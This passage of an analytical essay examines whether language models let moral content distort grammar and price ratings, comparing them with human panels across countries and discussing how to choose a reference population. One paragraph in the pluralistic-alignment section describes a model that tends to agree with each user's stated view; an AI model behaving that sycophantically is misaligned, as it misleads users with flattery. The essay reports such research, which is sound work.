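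Gjersoe and colleagues attribute the difference to individualism. They argue that Americans place more value on unique individuals, and therefore on the things that individuals have owned or made. However, the study didn't vary the owner's moral character, and a favourite celebrity isn't necessarily a good person. Its results are therefore about how much people value a connection to a particular person.

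The evidence on moral contamination suggests the opposite. Gjersoe and colleagues cite research in which Hindu Indian children aged four and five were more sensitive to physical and spiritual contagion than American children of the same age. They also cite a study by Meyer and colleagues in which Indian and American adults considered transplants from morally good and bad donors. Americans were mainly concerned about internal organs such as hearts. Indian respondents were also concerned about skin grafts and pacemakers, and because pacemakers are machines, biology can't fully explain that concern.

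We therefore can't say that people in one country separate morality from economic value more than people in another. Compared with Americans, an Indian panel might add less to the price of an admired person's sweater but take more off the price of a murderer's. Judged against that panel, a model trained mostly on American text could seem too influenced by morality when pricing the admired person's sweater and not influenced enough when pricing the murderer's.

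### What correlation to expect from people

None of these experiments provides the missing correlation between people's moral and economic ratings, but the sweater results suggest how large it might be. Compared with no description, an immoral designer lowered the rating by 0.85 points and an immoral wearer by 1.76 on the nine-point scale, which spans eight points. Proportionally, these drops would be about 2.1 and 4.4 points on Cho and colleagues' 20-point scale.

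Suppose that people know what each object costs and that their scores for the objects alone have a standard deviation of 3 points, roughly what logarithmic steps give for the watches and clocks. Suppose also that a bad deed lowers each score by δ points, that good and neutral deeds change nothing, and that people give the seven good, three neutral and seven bad deeds moral ratings of +8, 0 and -8. If the objects' prices are unrelated to the deeds, the correlation between moral and economic ratings is

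$$r=\frac{0.454\,\delta}{\sqrt{9+0.242\,\delta^2}}$$

The numerator reflects how closely the penalty follows the moral ratings, and the denominator is the total spread of the economic scores. The correlation with price is 3 divided by that same spread.

| Points lost beside a bad deed | Correlation with moral ratings | Correlation with price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| 2.1, as for the immoral designer | 0.30 | 0.95 |
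| 4.4, as for the immoral wearer | 0.54 | 0.81 |

The last two rows are probably too high for real people. A clock on display has a weaker connection to a crime than a sweater has to its designer, and wanting a sweater isn't the same as pricing it. People's uncertainty about prices would also add noise, lowering both correlations. But even a penalty of one point, a twentieth of the scale, would move the human correlation noticeably away from zero.

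Some models' moral and economic ratings have correlations in this range. Cho and colleagues report 0.28 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 0.46 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano and 0.53 for Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. But the correlations between these models' economic ratings and price were 0.78, 0.60 and 0.60, well below those in the table. A penalty as large as the one for the immoral wearer could produce similar moral correlations, but it would leave the ratings much closer to the real prices than these models' ratings are.

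Qwen2.5 7B is further from the human results. To match its moral correlation of 0.73, people would have to rate every object beside a bad deed almost 8 points lower, and their ratings would still have a correlation of about 0.61 with price, compared with the model's 0.24. On these assumptions, the moral effect on the model's ratings is nearly twice the effect estimated from the most strongly affected sweater, and something else must also be making its price ratings less accurate.

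The expected correlation also depends on which acts people consider moral matters. Stellar and Willer's raffle could work only if participants thought poor labour practices were wrong. Suppose a population did not consider three of the seven bad deeds moral matters, rated them 0 and did not lower their ratings of the objects beside them. If these people still took 4.4 points off the objects beside the other four, the correlation would fall from 0.54 to 0.44.

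Communities disagree about whether food, dress, sex and religious observance are moral matters, so a set of sentences on those topics would be harder to interpret. The problem is probably small for Cho and colleagues' most extreme deeds, because few people anywhere would regard selling fake cancer medicine as morally neutral. Researchers can check by asking people whether an act is a moral matter before asking how good or bad it is. On a single scale, a rating of 0 could mean either that the act is neither good nor bad or that the question doesn't apply.

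Unlike people, models might also give sentences low ratings because they are improbable, and sentences about bad deeds and sentences with bad grammar might both be improbable. Cho and colleagues tested this with perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is for a model. In Qwen2.5 7B, perplexity correlated at -0.589 with grammar ratings but only -0.149 with moral ratings. When they used sentences with similar perplexity at every level of grammar, the correlation between moral and grammar ratings was still 0.40, so improbable wording explains little of that correlation.

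They also report a correlation of 0.0491 after adjusting for perplexity, and describe it as high and significant (*p* < 0.001). With 68 sentences, a correlation that small would be far from significant. The decimal point is probably misplaced, and 0.491 would agree with the other results.

The sweater experiment would be easy to repeat with models, but some questions would mean something different. When people say they wouldn't want to wear a murderer's sweater, they report a feeling about their own body. A model's answer is at best a prediction of what people would say, and a low rating could be an accurate prediction. Asking what the sweater would sell for in a shop where nobody knows its history avoids this problem, because both people and models can answer and the owner's character is irrelevant. If learning about the owner made people want the sweater less but didn't change the price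 they gave, while a model lowered its price too, the model would be confusing the sweater's appeal with its selling price, which people had judged separately.

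## Surveys comparing models with different human populations

The correlation of 0.05 between people's moral and grammar ratings comes from native English speakers who take surveys on Prolific. People elsewhere might judge the same deeds differently, but Cho and colleagues didn't repeat their study in other countries. Other researchers have compared models with people from dozens of countries, although they asked about values and moral views, not grammar or prices. Their results show whose views a model's answers resemble, which can help in choosing a reference population.

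### Measuring how close a model is to a country

Researchers usually start with a survey that people in many countries have already taken. They put the same questions to a model and calculate how closely its answers match those of each national sample. One common measure is the average distance between the two sets of answers, and another is their correlation. In this invented example, people and a model say how justifiable four acts are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always):

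| Act | Model | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Sex before marriage | 8 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Avoiding a bus fare | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Taking a bribe | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **Average distance from the model** | | **0.5** | **1.75** | **3.25** |
| **Correlation with the model** | | **0.99** | **1.00** | **-0.10** |

The model is close to Country A and far from Country C on both measures. People in Country B rank the acts in almost the same order as the model but are much stricter about divorce and sex, a difference the correlation does not reflect.

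### The 464 moral scenarios

The frequently cited paper *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 short scenarios with people's average ratings. The scenarios and human ratings came from five earlier papers, and the comparison didn't use national samples. The scenarios range from yelling at a server to saving someone from an oncoming car. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 another 16 scenarios as examples before asking it to rate the 464. Its ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's.

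The correlation is high partly because the scenarios vary so widely that a model can achieve much of it by distinguishing rescues from assaults. If the scenarios had a quarter of the spread and the scatter stayed the same, the correlation would be only about 0.6. GPT-3.5 also disagreed with people in cases with competing loyalties. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 didn't, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

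One of the five sets comes from Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues' *Impression formation stimuli* (2022). They recruited 400 people in the United States through Prolific, with an average age of 34, and collected 100 ratings for each of 160 statements. The averages are therefore more precise than those of Cho and colleagues, who had 41 ratings per sentence, but the convenience sample may not represent Americans in general. Within this set, Dillion and colleagues found correlations above 0.93 for each gender and age group, though all of these groups were Americans on Prolific.

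*Moral foundations vignettes* (Clifford, Iyengar and colleagues, 2015) provides another set of scenarios, written to fit moral foundations theory, which divides morality into areas such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority. People in WEIRD societies tend to show less respect for authority and less loyalty to local groups than people elsewhere, so panels in other countries might well give some of these scenarios different norms.

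The match with GPT-3.5 may therefore hold only for people like the original raters. Dillion and colleagues anticipated this, writing that models would be most accurate for Western English speakers and couldn't model people such as the Hadza of Tanzania, whose culture is missing from the training text. They also called their result "just one anecdote". *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), a critique, cites the study as an example of researchers suggesting that models can simulate human psychology, which makes the study's claims sound bolder than they were.

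### Similarity to the model across 49 countries

In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) compared the answers of OpenAI's GPT to World Values Survey questions with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries. The survey covers subjects such as family, religion, trust and politics. The researchers asked GPT each question 1,000 times and correlated its answers with each country's average answers to get one similarity score per country.

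They then compared these scores with each country's cultural distance from the United States, using a scale from Muthukrishna and colleagues (2020). Across the 49 countries on the scale, the correlation was -0.70, meaning that GPT's answers tended to be less like those of people in countries culturally further from the United States. In the abstract, they attribute this figure to cognitive tasks, but they calculated it from the survey answers.

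The -0.70 describes a trend across countries, not the correlation between GPT and any group of people. Squaring it shows that cultural distance accounts for about half of the variation in similarity. With 49 countries, the 95% interval runs from about -0.82 to -0.52, so the trend is clear but its exact strength is uncertain.

Culture may not be the whole explanation. Similarity to GPT correlated at 0.85 with income per person (on a logarithmic scale) and at 0.69 with the share of people who use the internet. People in rich, connected countries also write more of the text that models learn from, so the effects of culture, wealth and training data are hard to separate.

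GPT's survey responses were most similar to those from the United States and Uruguay, while those from Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the least similar. But GPT was an outlier from every country, including the United States, on two of the main dimensions along which countries differ.

Atari and colleagues also tested a judgment with no obvious moral content, asking which two of three things go together, such as shampoo, hair and beard. People in WEIRD societies are more likely to pair hair with beard, because they belong to the same category, while people elsewhere are more likely to pair hair with shampoo, because shampoo is used on hair. GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. The choice of reference population can therefore affect the non-moral half of a comparison too.

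### What makes one country closer than another

Two national samples can have the same average answer and still be very different, so some researchers compare the whole distribution of answers. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, did this with five models and the World Values Survey. Their measure builds on the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$JSD=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i},\qquad m_i=\frac{p_i+q_i}{2}$$

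Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of the model's answers that are option *i*, and *q<sub>i</sub>* is the share of people in a country who choose it. The result is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common.

When asked whether it is justified for a man to beat his wife, GPT-3.5 chose "never justified", as did 91% of respondents in New Zealand but only 23% in Tajikistan. If the model always gives that answer and we group the other answers together, the divergence is 0.05 for New Zealand and 0.57 for Tajikistan.

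Zhou and colleagues averaged over all the questions and ranked the countries by their similarity to each model. They compared this ranking with a ranking for each part of WEIRD, using Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of country pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For democracy, tau was 0.42 for GPT-3.5 and 0.30 for BLOOM, whose training text covers 46 languages. Ignoring ties, GPT-3.5's ranking agrees with the democracy ranking on 71% of pairs and BLOOM's on 65%. Multilingual training may have weakened the pattern, though it is still present in BLOOM.

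For income, tau was only 0.17 for GPT-3.5, which is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.85 that Atari and colleagues found. The difference in statistics can't explain the gap, since a correlation of 0.85 would normally correspond to a tau of about 0.65. The gap may instead come from how the two studies measured similarity. Comparing distributions takes into account how strict a country is overall, which correlating average answers ignores, as with Country B.

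A poorer country therefore may not provide a contrasting panel. It would be safer to choose countries by how their residents answer questions like those in the study. Zhou and colleagues also checked the models' answers against human rights charters, which don't depend on a choice of country.

### Asking in another language

Speakers of a language are another possible reference population. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked 13 openly available models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish whether acts were permissible. In one of their four data sets, speakers of each language had supplied the judgments, so they scored the models' Hindi answers against those of Hindi speakers.

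The scores use F1, a measure of accuracy that reaches 1 when a model agrees with the human majority every time. The models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

The Hindi score of 0.32 is suspiciously low. If a question has two possible answers and each is right half the time, a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.33. A difference in moral opinion could explain the Hindi score, but so could a poor understanding of Hindi or a strong bias towards one answer.

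Models also did not do best in the language of the people who supplied the judgments. On a Chinese data set that Farid and colleagues translated into the other languages, the highest score was 0.51, in Russian. (English led according to the paper's summary, but the detailed results show Russian.) In one model's explanations, appeals to consequences were the most common kind in every language except Hindi, where appeals to duty were more common. Changing the language affected the verdicts but did not reliably make the model reason like that language's speakers.

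Translating the 68 moral sentences into Hindi would raise the same problem. A model with weak Hindi might give poor grammar ratings regardless of the deed described. Mistakes in its ratings of the neutral sentences would be a sign that its Hindi is weak.

### Asking a model to answer as someone else

Researchers can also ask a model to predict how a particular group of people would answer, which is a different task from giving its own answers. PsyPost's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* describes a study that compared models' estimates of moral concern in different countries with survey data. The models consistently overestimated how much people in Western countries such as the United States and Canada cared about moral matters. A model whose own answers are close to those of Americans may therefore still be wrong about what Americans think.

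Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, compared several such instructions. They placed the answers on a well-known cultural map with two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression values. When they asked Google's Gemma-4-31B to answer as a typical person, its answers fell in the map's Catholic European zone. Asking it to answer as the average person in a particular country moved its answers only part of the way towards that country.

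In one study, researchers turned real respondents' answers to some World Values Survey questions into short descriptions of each person's values, then asked models to answer other questions as those people. Across 12 models and ten countries, the models' average answers were usually closer to the real averages than when the instructions gave only a country or details such as age and education. Results improved most for countries that are rare in training data, such as Ghana.

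These results support defining a population by its values as well as its nationality. But they don't show that a model can replace a panel, since the method needs survey answers from real people. Abels and colleagues also warn that better averages don't imply accurate predictions for individuals.

### Too little spread

Even with these descriptions, the models' answers varied much less than people's. Abels and colleagues measured this with normalized variance, which is the variance of the answers divided by the largest variance the scale allows. If half of a country answers 1 on a five-point scale and the other half answers 5, the average is 3 and the normalized variance is 1. A model that always answers 3 agrees with nobody in the country, yet it has the same average, with a normalized variance of 0.

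They corrected the spread by adjusting the probability that a model assigns to each answer:

$$q_k\propto p_k^{1/T}e^{\beta r_k}$$

Here *p<sub>k</sub>* is the model's original probability for option *k*, *q<sub>k</sub>* is the new one, and *r<sub>k</sub>* is the option's position on the scale. Values of *T* above 1 make the probabilities more even, and *β* shifts them so that the average stays the same. This adjustment brought the spread of the model's answers much closer to that of people's answers. But Abels and colleagues chose *T* using human answers to the other questions, so the extra variety came from the survey rather than from anything the model had learned about disagreement.

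Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, tried to repeat 14 psychology studies with GPT-3.5 in place of people. They couldn't analyse six of the studies because different runs gave almost identical answers to questions on topics like politics and moral philosophy, as if there were one correct answer. These uniform answers could also depend on the order of the answer options. GPT-3.5 called itself conservative in 99.6% of runs with one order and liberal in 99.3% with the order reversed.

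Repeated runs of a model are more like one person's answers than a panel's, so little variation between them is a problem mainly when researchers treat 1,000 answers from one model as a sample of 1,000 people.

### Social groups within countries

People in the same country can also disagree widely. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten commercial models with 50,116 individual respondents to the European Social Survey, which covers 29 European countries and Israel. They asked each question 20 times and used each model's most common answer. The alignment between a person and a model on one question is

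$$A=1-\frac{|a_{\text{person}}-a_{\text{model}}|}{R}$$

where *R* is the number of answer options. If a person answers 2 on a five-option question and the model answers 3, the score is 0.8. If they choose opposite ends, it is 0.2, because the largest possible distance is 4 and the formula divides by 5. Scores near the middle of the range therefore indicate less agreement than they seem to.

Among countries, Swedes were the closest to the models on average and Bulgarians the furthest. The gap between them was about 0.09, or about half a point on a six-option question. Among social groups, the gap was 0.05 between Protestants and Muslim or Eastern Orthodox respondents, 0.04 between the people most and least comfortable with their household income, and 0.01 between women and men. More educated people were also closer to the models.

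To test whether differences in education, income and religion explained the national gaps, Wightman and colleagues reweighted each country's respondents to resemble the whole sample. The gaps hardly changed. Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in individual alignment, depending on the model. For every model, that was at least comparable to what 15 social characteristics explained together. Country and those characteristics combined explained between 28% and 43%.

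How much country mattered also depended on the questions. For most models, country explained much less on 21 questions about general personal values than on the full set, which includes practical issues such as gender equality. A new panel for the moral sentences should therefore record religion, education and income as well as country, and shouldn't assume that country matters equally for every deed.

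The two models with the highest alignment, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, tended to choose the middle of the scale, which can raise a score without real agreement. If people's answers are spread evenly over five options, always answering 3 gives an average alignment of 0.76, compared with 0.60 for always answering 1. The models also received every question in English, which makes it harder to be sure that they and the respondents were answering the same question.

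### Five types of people

It is also possible to ignore borders and group people by their values. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, scored about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents on ten kinds of personal value, such as power, tradition and benevolence, and sorted them into five types. They then placed models in the same ten-dimensional space. The last two columns count the models in their main table by closest type:

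| Type | Share of people | Distance from the human average | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious Idealist | 37.1% | 0.171 | 0 | 0 |
| Conventional Authority | 14.4% | 0.316 | 3 | 3 |
| Quiet Conformist | 24.4% | 0.499 | 0 | 6 |
| Driven Achiever | 13.7% | 0.322 | 0 | 0 |
| Dynamic Challenger | 10.5% | 0.691 | 9 | 1 |

No model was closest to the largest group of people. Zhang and colleagues say that most leading models resemble the rarest type, the Dynamic Challenger, which scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. Nine of the 12 closed models resemble this type, but only one of the ten open models does.

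The human type closest to a model may still be far from it. Qwen2.5 7B, the model that Cho and colleagues studied in most detail, was nearest to the Quiet Conformist, but its distance from the human average was 0.909, greater than that of any of the five types. Most models were also further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. A researcher could recruit a panel of each type and test whether moral content affects the panels' grammar ratings differently, but none of the panels would closely match Qwen2.5 7B's values.

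The study also found too little spread, with 11 of 21 representative models varying less than any national sample.

### Moral views and moral influence

These surveys measure how far a model's moral views are from people's. Over-influence concerns how much a moral view changes a rating of something else. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, rated moral scenarios much as people did, but its grammar ratings followed its moral ratings far more closely than the panel's did. A model could also approve of selling fake medicine, unlike almost everyone else, and still give a sentence about it full marks for grammar.

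The survey results alone therefore can't confirm or refute over-influence, whichever population they use. They are more useful for deciding where to collect new ratings. For example, panels in Sweden and Bulgaria would show whether the near-zero human correlation holds in two countries whose values differ noticeably, if each panel rated sentences in its own language.

The ratings from Mickelberg and colleagues come closer to testing moral influence, because people judged each person's competence as well as the morality of the behaviour. Both scales run from -4 to 4:

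| Behaviour | Morality | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Having an affair with a best friend's wife | -3.40 | -1.68 |
| Loosening a noisy neighbour's wheel nuts | -3.16 | -1.10 |
| Failing a driving test for the fourth time | -0.07 | -2.09 |
| Always winning at Trivial Pursuit | 0.16 | 2.08 |

People rated both having an affair and loosening wheel nuts as signs of incompetence, even though an affair is weak evidence of how capable someone is and loosening wheel nuts takes some skill. Moral judgments seem to influence competence ratings more than the reverse, since failing a test and winning a quiz hardly affected the moral ratings. Some low competence ratings are reasonable, such as those for a person who leaves children in a hot car. The raters also judged both morality and competence for the same statement, which may have made the two ratings more alike.

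Researchers could ask models to rate the same 160 statements and compare the link between their morality and competence ratings with the link in these data. The human baseline would probably be well above zero, so a model whose competence ratings followed its moral ratings might link the two no more strongly than people do.

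## How the choice of reference changes the verdict

If people's ratings of competence, grammar or price follow their moral ratings, a model whose ratings do the same may be no more influenced by morality than people are. Cho and colleagues compared models against a human correlation of 0.05, and a human panel with a higher correlation would change the verdict on some of the models they describe as entangled.

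### The same models against different panels

The table below compares published model correlations with four possible human correlations. For grammar, the 0.05 was measured and the other three are hypothetical. For price, all four are hypothetical, because nobody has asked people what the objects are worth. Cho and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.05 for the price sentences, but it is between people's moral ratings and the objects' retail prices.

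The thresholds and verdicts are a recalculation, not results from the paper. They are based on 68 sentences and a 5% significance level. They use the simpler of the two usual tests, which treats the human and model correlations as independent. "Yes" means the model's correlation is significantly higher than the panel's.

| Rating and model | Model's correlation with its moral ratings | Panel at -0.20 (hypothetical) | Panel at 0.05 (hypothetical for price) | Panel at 0.20 (hypothetical) | Panel at 0.30 (hypothetical) |
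|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Correlation a model needs* | | *0.14* | *0.37* | *0.50* | *0.57* |
| Grammar, GPT-3.5 | 0.58 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grammar, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.46 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Grammar, Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Grammar, Qwen2.5 72B | 0.39 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Grammar, Gemma-2 9B | 0.33 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Grammar, Mistral Small 24B | 0.17 | Yes | No | No | No |
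| Price, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.73 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Price, Qwen3 235B | 0.53 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Price, GPT-5.4 nano | 0.46 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Price, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.28 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Price, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.00 | No | No | No | No |

Qwen2.5 7B's result depends on the panel for grammar but not for price. A human correlation of 0.20 is quite possible for grammar, since it lies within the 95% interval around the real result. For price, the experiments with sweaters and stolen money make a human correlation above zero plausible.

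A "no" doesn't mean the model matches the panel. Qwen2.5 7B's 0.46 is well above 0.20, but with only 68 sentences the gap could be due to chance.

Steiger's test, which accounts for people and models rating the same sentences, would lower the thresholds. For Qwen2.5 7B, the test's term *c* is about 0.67. If *c* were the same for the hypothetical panels, this model would need correlations of about 0.24, 0.38 and 0.47 to differ from panels at 0.05, 0.20 and 0.30, respectively. Its grammar result would exceed the threshold for the 0.20 panel but fall just short of the one for the 0.30 panel.

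Researchers who think morality shouldn't affect grammar ratings at all can skip the panel and compare each model with zero. Zero is a fixed number with no sampling error, so a correlation of 0.24 is enough to differ from it significantly. Cho and colleagues use this standard for the stars in their chart of model correlations. Gemma-2 9B gets a star for grammar and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gets one for price, although neither differs significantly from a panel at the 0.05 level in the table. A star is therefore evidence that a model's moral and non-moral ratings are correlated, but not that they are more strongly correlated than people's.

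A panel that separated morality and grammar perfectly would hardly change the results, because its correlation of zero would lower the threshold only from 0.37 to 0.33. A negative correlation, which could arise if many raters overcorrected for their disapproval of a deed, would make more difference. If the panel's correlation were -0.20, every model in the grammar rows would count as over-influenced.

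If the human correlation were -0.40, the threshold would be -0.08, and even Claude Opus 4.6 would count as over-influenced by morality when rating prices, even though its economic ratings have no correlation with its moral ratings and a 0.94 correlation with the logarithm of retail price. That verdict would fit the definition of over-influence but be badly misleading, because the whole difference would come from the panel's bias.

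### Whose ratings should count

Researchers can't use statistics to decide which panel to use. A similar question comes up in work on pluralistic alignment, which studies how AI systems should behave when the people they serve disagree. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three possibilities. A model can present all the reasonable views (Overton pluralism), adopt a particular view on request (steerable pluralism), or give each answer as often as a chosen population does (distributional pluralism).

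Tests of over-influence are closest to distributional pluralism, because they compare the pattern in a model's ratings with the pattern in a population's. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) argues that any such comparison must specify whose judgments define success.

#### A representative average

The case for a representative sample is that it gives everyone's ratings the same weight and stops researchers from choosing raters likely to give the expected result. Such a sample also suits a general chatbot, which almost anyone might use.

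A model can match the average and still be wrong about every group. In Wu and Bodhwani's hypothetical example, two groups of equal size choose option A 80% and 20% of the time. A model that swaps the two groups' answers gets the overall 50% exactly right but is off by 60 percentage points for each group. A grammar panel's near-zero correlation could likewise hide opposite biases.

An average also gives common opinions more weight, whether or not they are good. Sorensen and colleagues accept that a distributionally pluralistic model would repeat harmful views in proportion to their popularity. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) adds that social inequality shapes what people think, so copying the distribution of opinion can reproduce existing exclusions while seeming neutral.

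Current training methods may also move models away from the average. Sorensen and colleagues compared models with survey respondents, using a distance based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance from US respondents rose from 0.36 before instruction tuning to 0.52 after. The distance also rose in nearly all their other comparisons, but they tested only a few model families and call the evidence initial.

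#### The people who use the system or live with its decisions

Users and others affected by a system have a stronger claim to be the reference group than the general public, because they suffer from its mistakes. Sorensen and colleagues suggest judging models with a jury, which can represent a whole population or give some people more influence. For example, an online community could align its moderation system to a jury that includes the users who face the most harassment.

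Researchers would still have to decide how to combine the jurors' scores. One family of formulas that Sorensen and colleagues discuss is

$$W=\left[\frac{s_1^{\,p}+s_2^{\,p}+\dots+s_n^{\,p}}{n}\right]^{1/p},\qquad p=1-\alpha$$

where *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s<sub>n</sub>* are the jurors' scores, and a higher *α* gives more weight to the least satisfied jurors. Suppose three jurors give one system scores of 9, 9 and 3, and give another system 6, 6 and 6. With *α* = 0, the formula is an ordinary average, and the first system wins by 7 to 6. With *α* = 2, the second wins by 6 to 5.4. As *α* increases further, the result approaches the lowest individual score, which is 3 for the first system and 6 for the second.

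The main objection to relying on affected people is that they may benefit from a wrong answer. Someone claiming insurance for a stolen watch gains from a high valuation, and the insurer gains from a low one. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, describe *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* as proposing that all the relevant parties negotiate the standards for a system. They object that this process could endorse bad values if the parties hold them.

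A test across many answers may also fail to reflect any one user's experience. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a model can cover a wide range of views across its answers and still tend to agree with each user's stated view. For example, a model might match a jury's grammar ratings on average but rate a sentence higher after a user says they admire the narrator.

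#### Experts

Experts are the obvious choice when a task requires knowledge most people lack. For example, a motorcycle appraiser is more likely than a general panel to recognize an Arch KRGT-1. Kazeev and Phan also argue that raters without the right expertise judge answers by fluency, confidence and length.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives a more general argument for using the standards of a profession. It points out that the human ratings used to train models are usually judgments of "goodness-of-a-kind", such as how well a response follows instructions, rather than of overall goodness. It recommends aligning systems with standards that suit their task and role. An editing tool should therefore meet the standards of good editing, whatever its users think of the events in the text.

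But we don't know that experts are less prone to moral influence than other people. An appraiser might also value a clock less after reading about the crime committed beside it, and nobody has tested this with the sentences in the study. Sorensen and colleagues note that expert panels are also hard to assemble at scale. Linguists also have no special authority over the moral half of the comparison.

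#### Several populations side by side

Reporting results for several panels removes the need to defend one as the right choice and shows readers whether the choice matters. If every panel's correlation were between -0.20 and 0.30, Qwen2.5 7B would count as over-influenced on price under the test in the table, whichever panel readers preferred, but its grammar result would need a much more careful description.

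This approach doesn't give a single answer, which somebody may still need, for example to decide whether to release a product. More panels also give researchers more chances to find one that supports their view, although naming the panels before collecting data would reduce this risk. Smaller groups produce less precise averages, so Wu and Bodhwani recommend dividing a population further only when there is enough data to support it. They also recommend checking questions on which the groups agree, because if a model's answers differ by group there, it is producing stereotypes.

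Many studies don't yet provide the information needed for such comparisons. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and required each to specify both a pluralistic aim and a human reference based on data, which 29 did. Some of the other 41 came from neighbouring fields with different aims, so they shouldn't all be counted as failures.

#### A floor such as human rights

A floor is a minimum standard that applies whatever the panel thinks. The argument for a floor is strongest when a popular view would harm people. Zhou and colleagues found that models whose answers were less like those of WEIRD populations were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that violated human rights. These answers included agreement that "a man who cannot father children is not a real man".

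Zhou and colleagues used other language models to identify the violations, and a manual check found that 91% of these judgments were correct. The 9% error rate is larger than the difference between the models, so the finding is reliable only if the errors affected all the models about equally.

Human rights charters are a good reason to reject some moral ratings, but they don't set a limit on how much moral ratings may affect a grammar score. A model could rate every abuse the charters prohibit as wrong and still give low grammar scores to correct sentences describing those abuses. A minimum standard for grammar and price ratings therefore has to include accuracy.

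Kazeev and Phan propose a floor of this kind. They want developers to aim for competence within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and to adapt to different cultures only within those limits. They cite two surveys as evidence that popular values can fall below the floor. In one, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe is never justifiable. In the other, 68% of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services. The European figure is weaker evidence, because someone can believe that bribery works without approving of it.

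One objection is that this floor is a product of one culture. Kazeev and Phan accept that it comes from a particular tradition, but reply that each part is judged by something other than popular opinion, such as facts for accuracy and results for competence. I find this convincing for retail prices, which don't depend on the rater's culture. It is less convincing for grammar, because speakers' usage determines what counts as an error in their dialect.

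Another objection is that a floor chosen by experts or companies lacks democratic legitimacy. Kazeev and Phan reply that majorities can be wrong, and that "aggregate preference" in practice means the preferences of whichever raters a project could afford. The second point applies to many human baselines, including panels from Prolific.

### Correcting a crime report

Suppose a police force uses a model to correct the grammar of crime reports, and a representative panel's moral and grammar ratings correlate at 0.30. If the two sets of ratings have the same spread, the panel's grammar ratings are about 4.8 points lower for a deed rated -8 than for one rated +8. A well-formed sentence that scores 9 in an account of a rescue would then score 4.2 in an account of an attack.

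A model that copied this pattern would show no over-influence relative to the panel. But if the software rewrote every sentence that scored below 5, it would change the account of the attack and not the account of the rescue, although neither contained an error. That could do damage, because replacing "pushed" with "assaulted" in a witness statement might change its legal meaning.

This task still requires human judgment. The police force has to choose a variety of English for its reports, and it should probably tell the model to leave "they was" unchanged when quoting a witness. Linguists and local speakers can help with both decisions. Once the force has made them, the seriousness of the crime does not affect whether a sentence is correct.

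### Pricing a stolen watch

Suppose an insurer asks a model for the replacement cost of a stolen Omega Speedmaster, the $7,500 watch from the study. The policyholder needs enough money to buy another, and the theft doesn't change what a shop charges for one, even if people find stolen property less appealing.

Even a small moral penalty could cause a large error in a model's dollar estimate. If the study's economic scale is read as logarithmic, one point represents a factor of about two. A model that subtracted one point because of the theft would value the watch at about $3,760, half its real price. A model asked directly for a dollar amount might make a smaller or larger error.

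Under the assumptions used earlier for the sweater experiments, a one-point penalty beside every bad deed would produce a correlation of about 0.15 between moral and economic ratings. With 68 sentences, that wouldn't differ significantly from zero or from a human panel's correlation of 0.20. A model could therefore pass these tests of over-influence and still halve the payment to a victim of theft.

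The right reference changes if the insurer asks a different question. Suppose the police recover the watch after the insurer has paid the claim, and the insurer wants to estimate what it would sell for at an auction where its history is disclosed. The bidders would then be the relevant population, and if they dislike stolen goods, a model that ignored this would overestimate the price.

The insurer's own rules also matter, such as whether it pays for a new watch or deducts for age. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) studied how well models follow different organizations' policies. In one domain, models with similar accuracy differed greatly in how closely their decision process matched the organization's policy. An insurer should therefore check more than a model's average valuation error. It could submit the same watch as stolen, lost and damaged in a fire, and see whether the model's estimate of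 the replacement cost changes.

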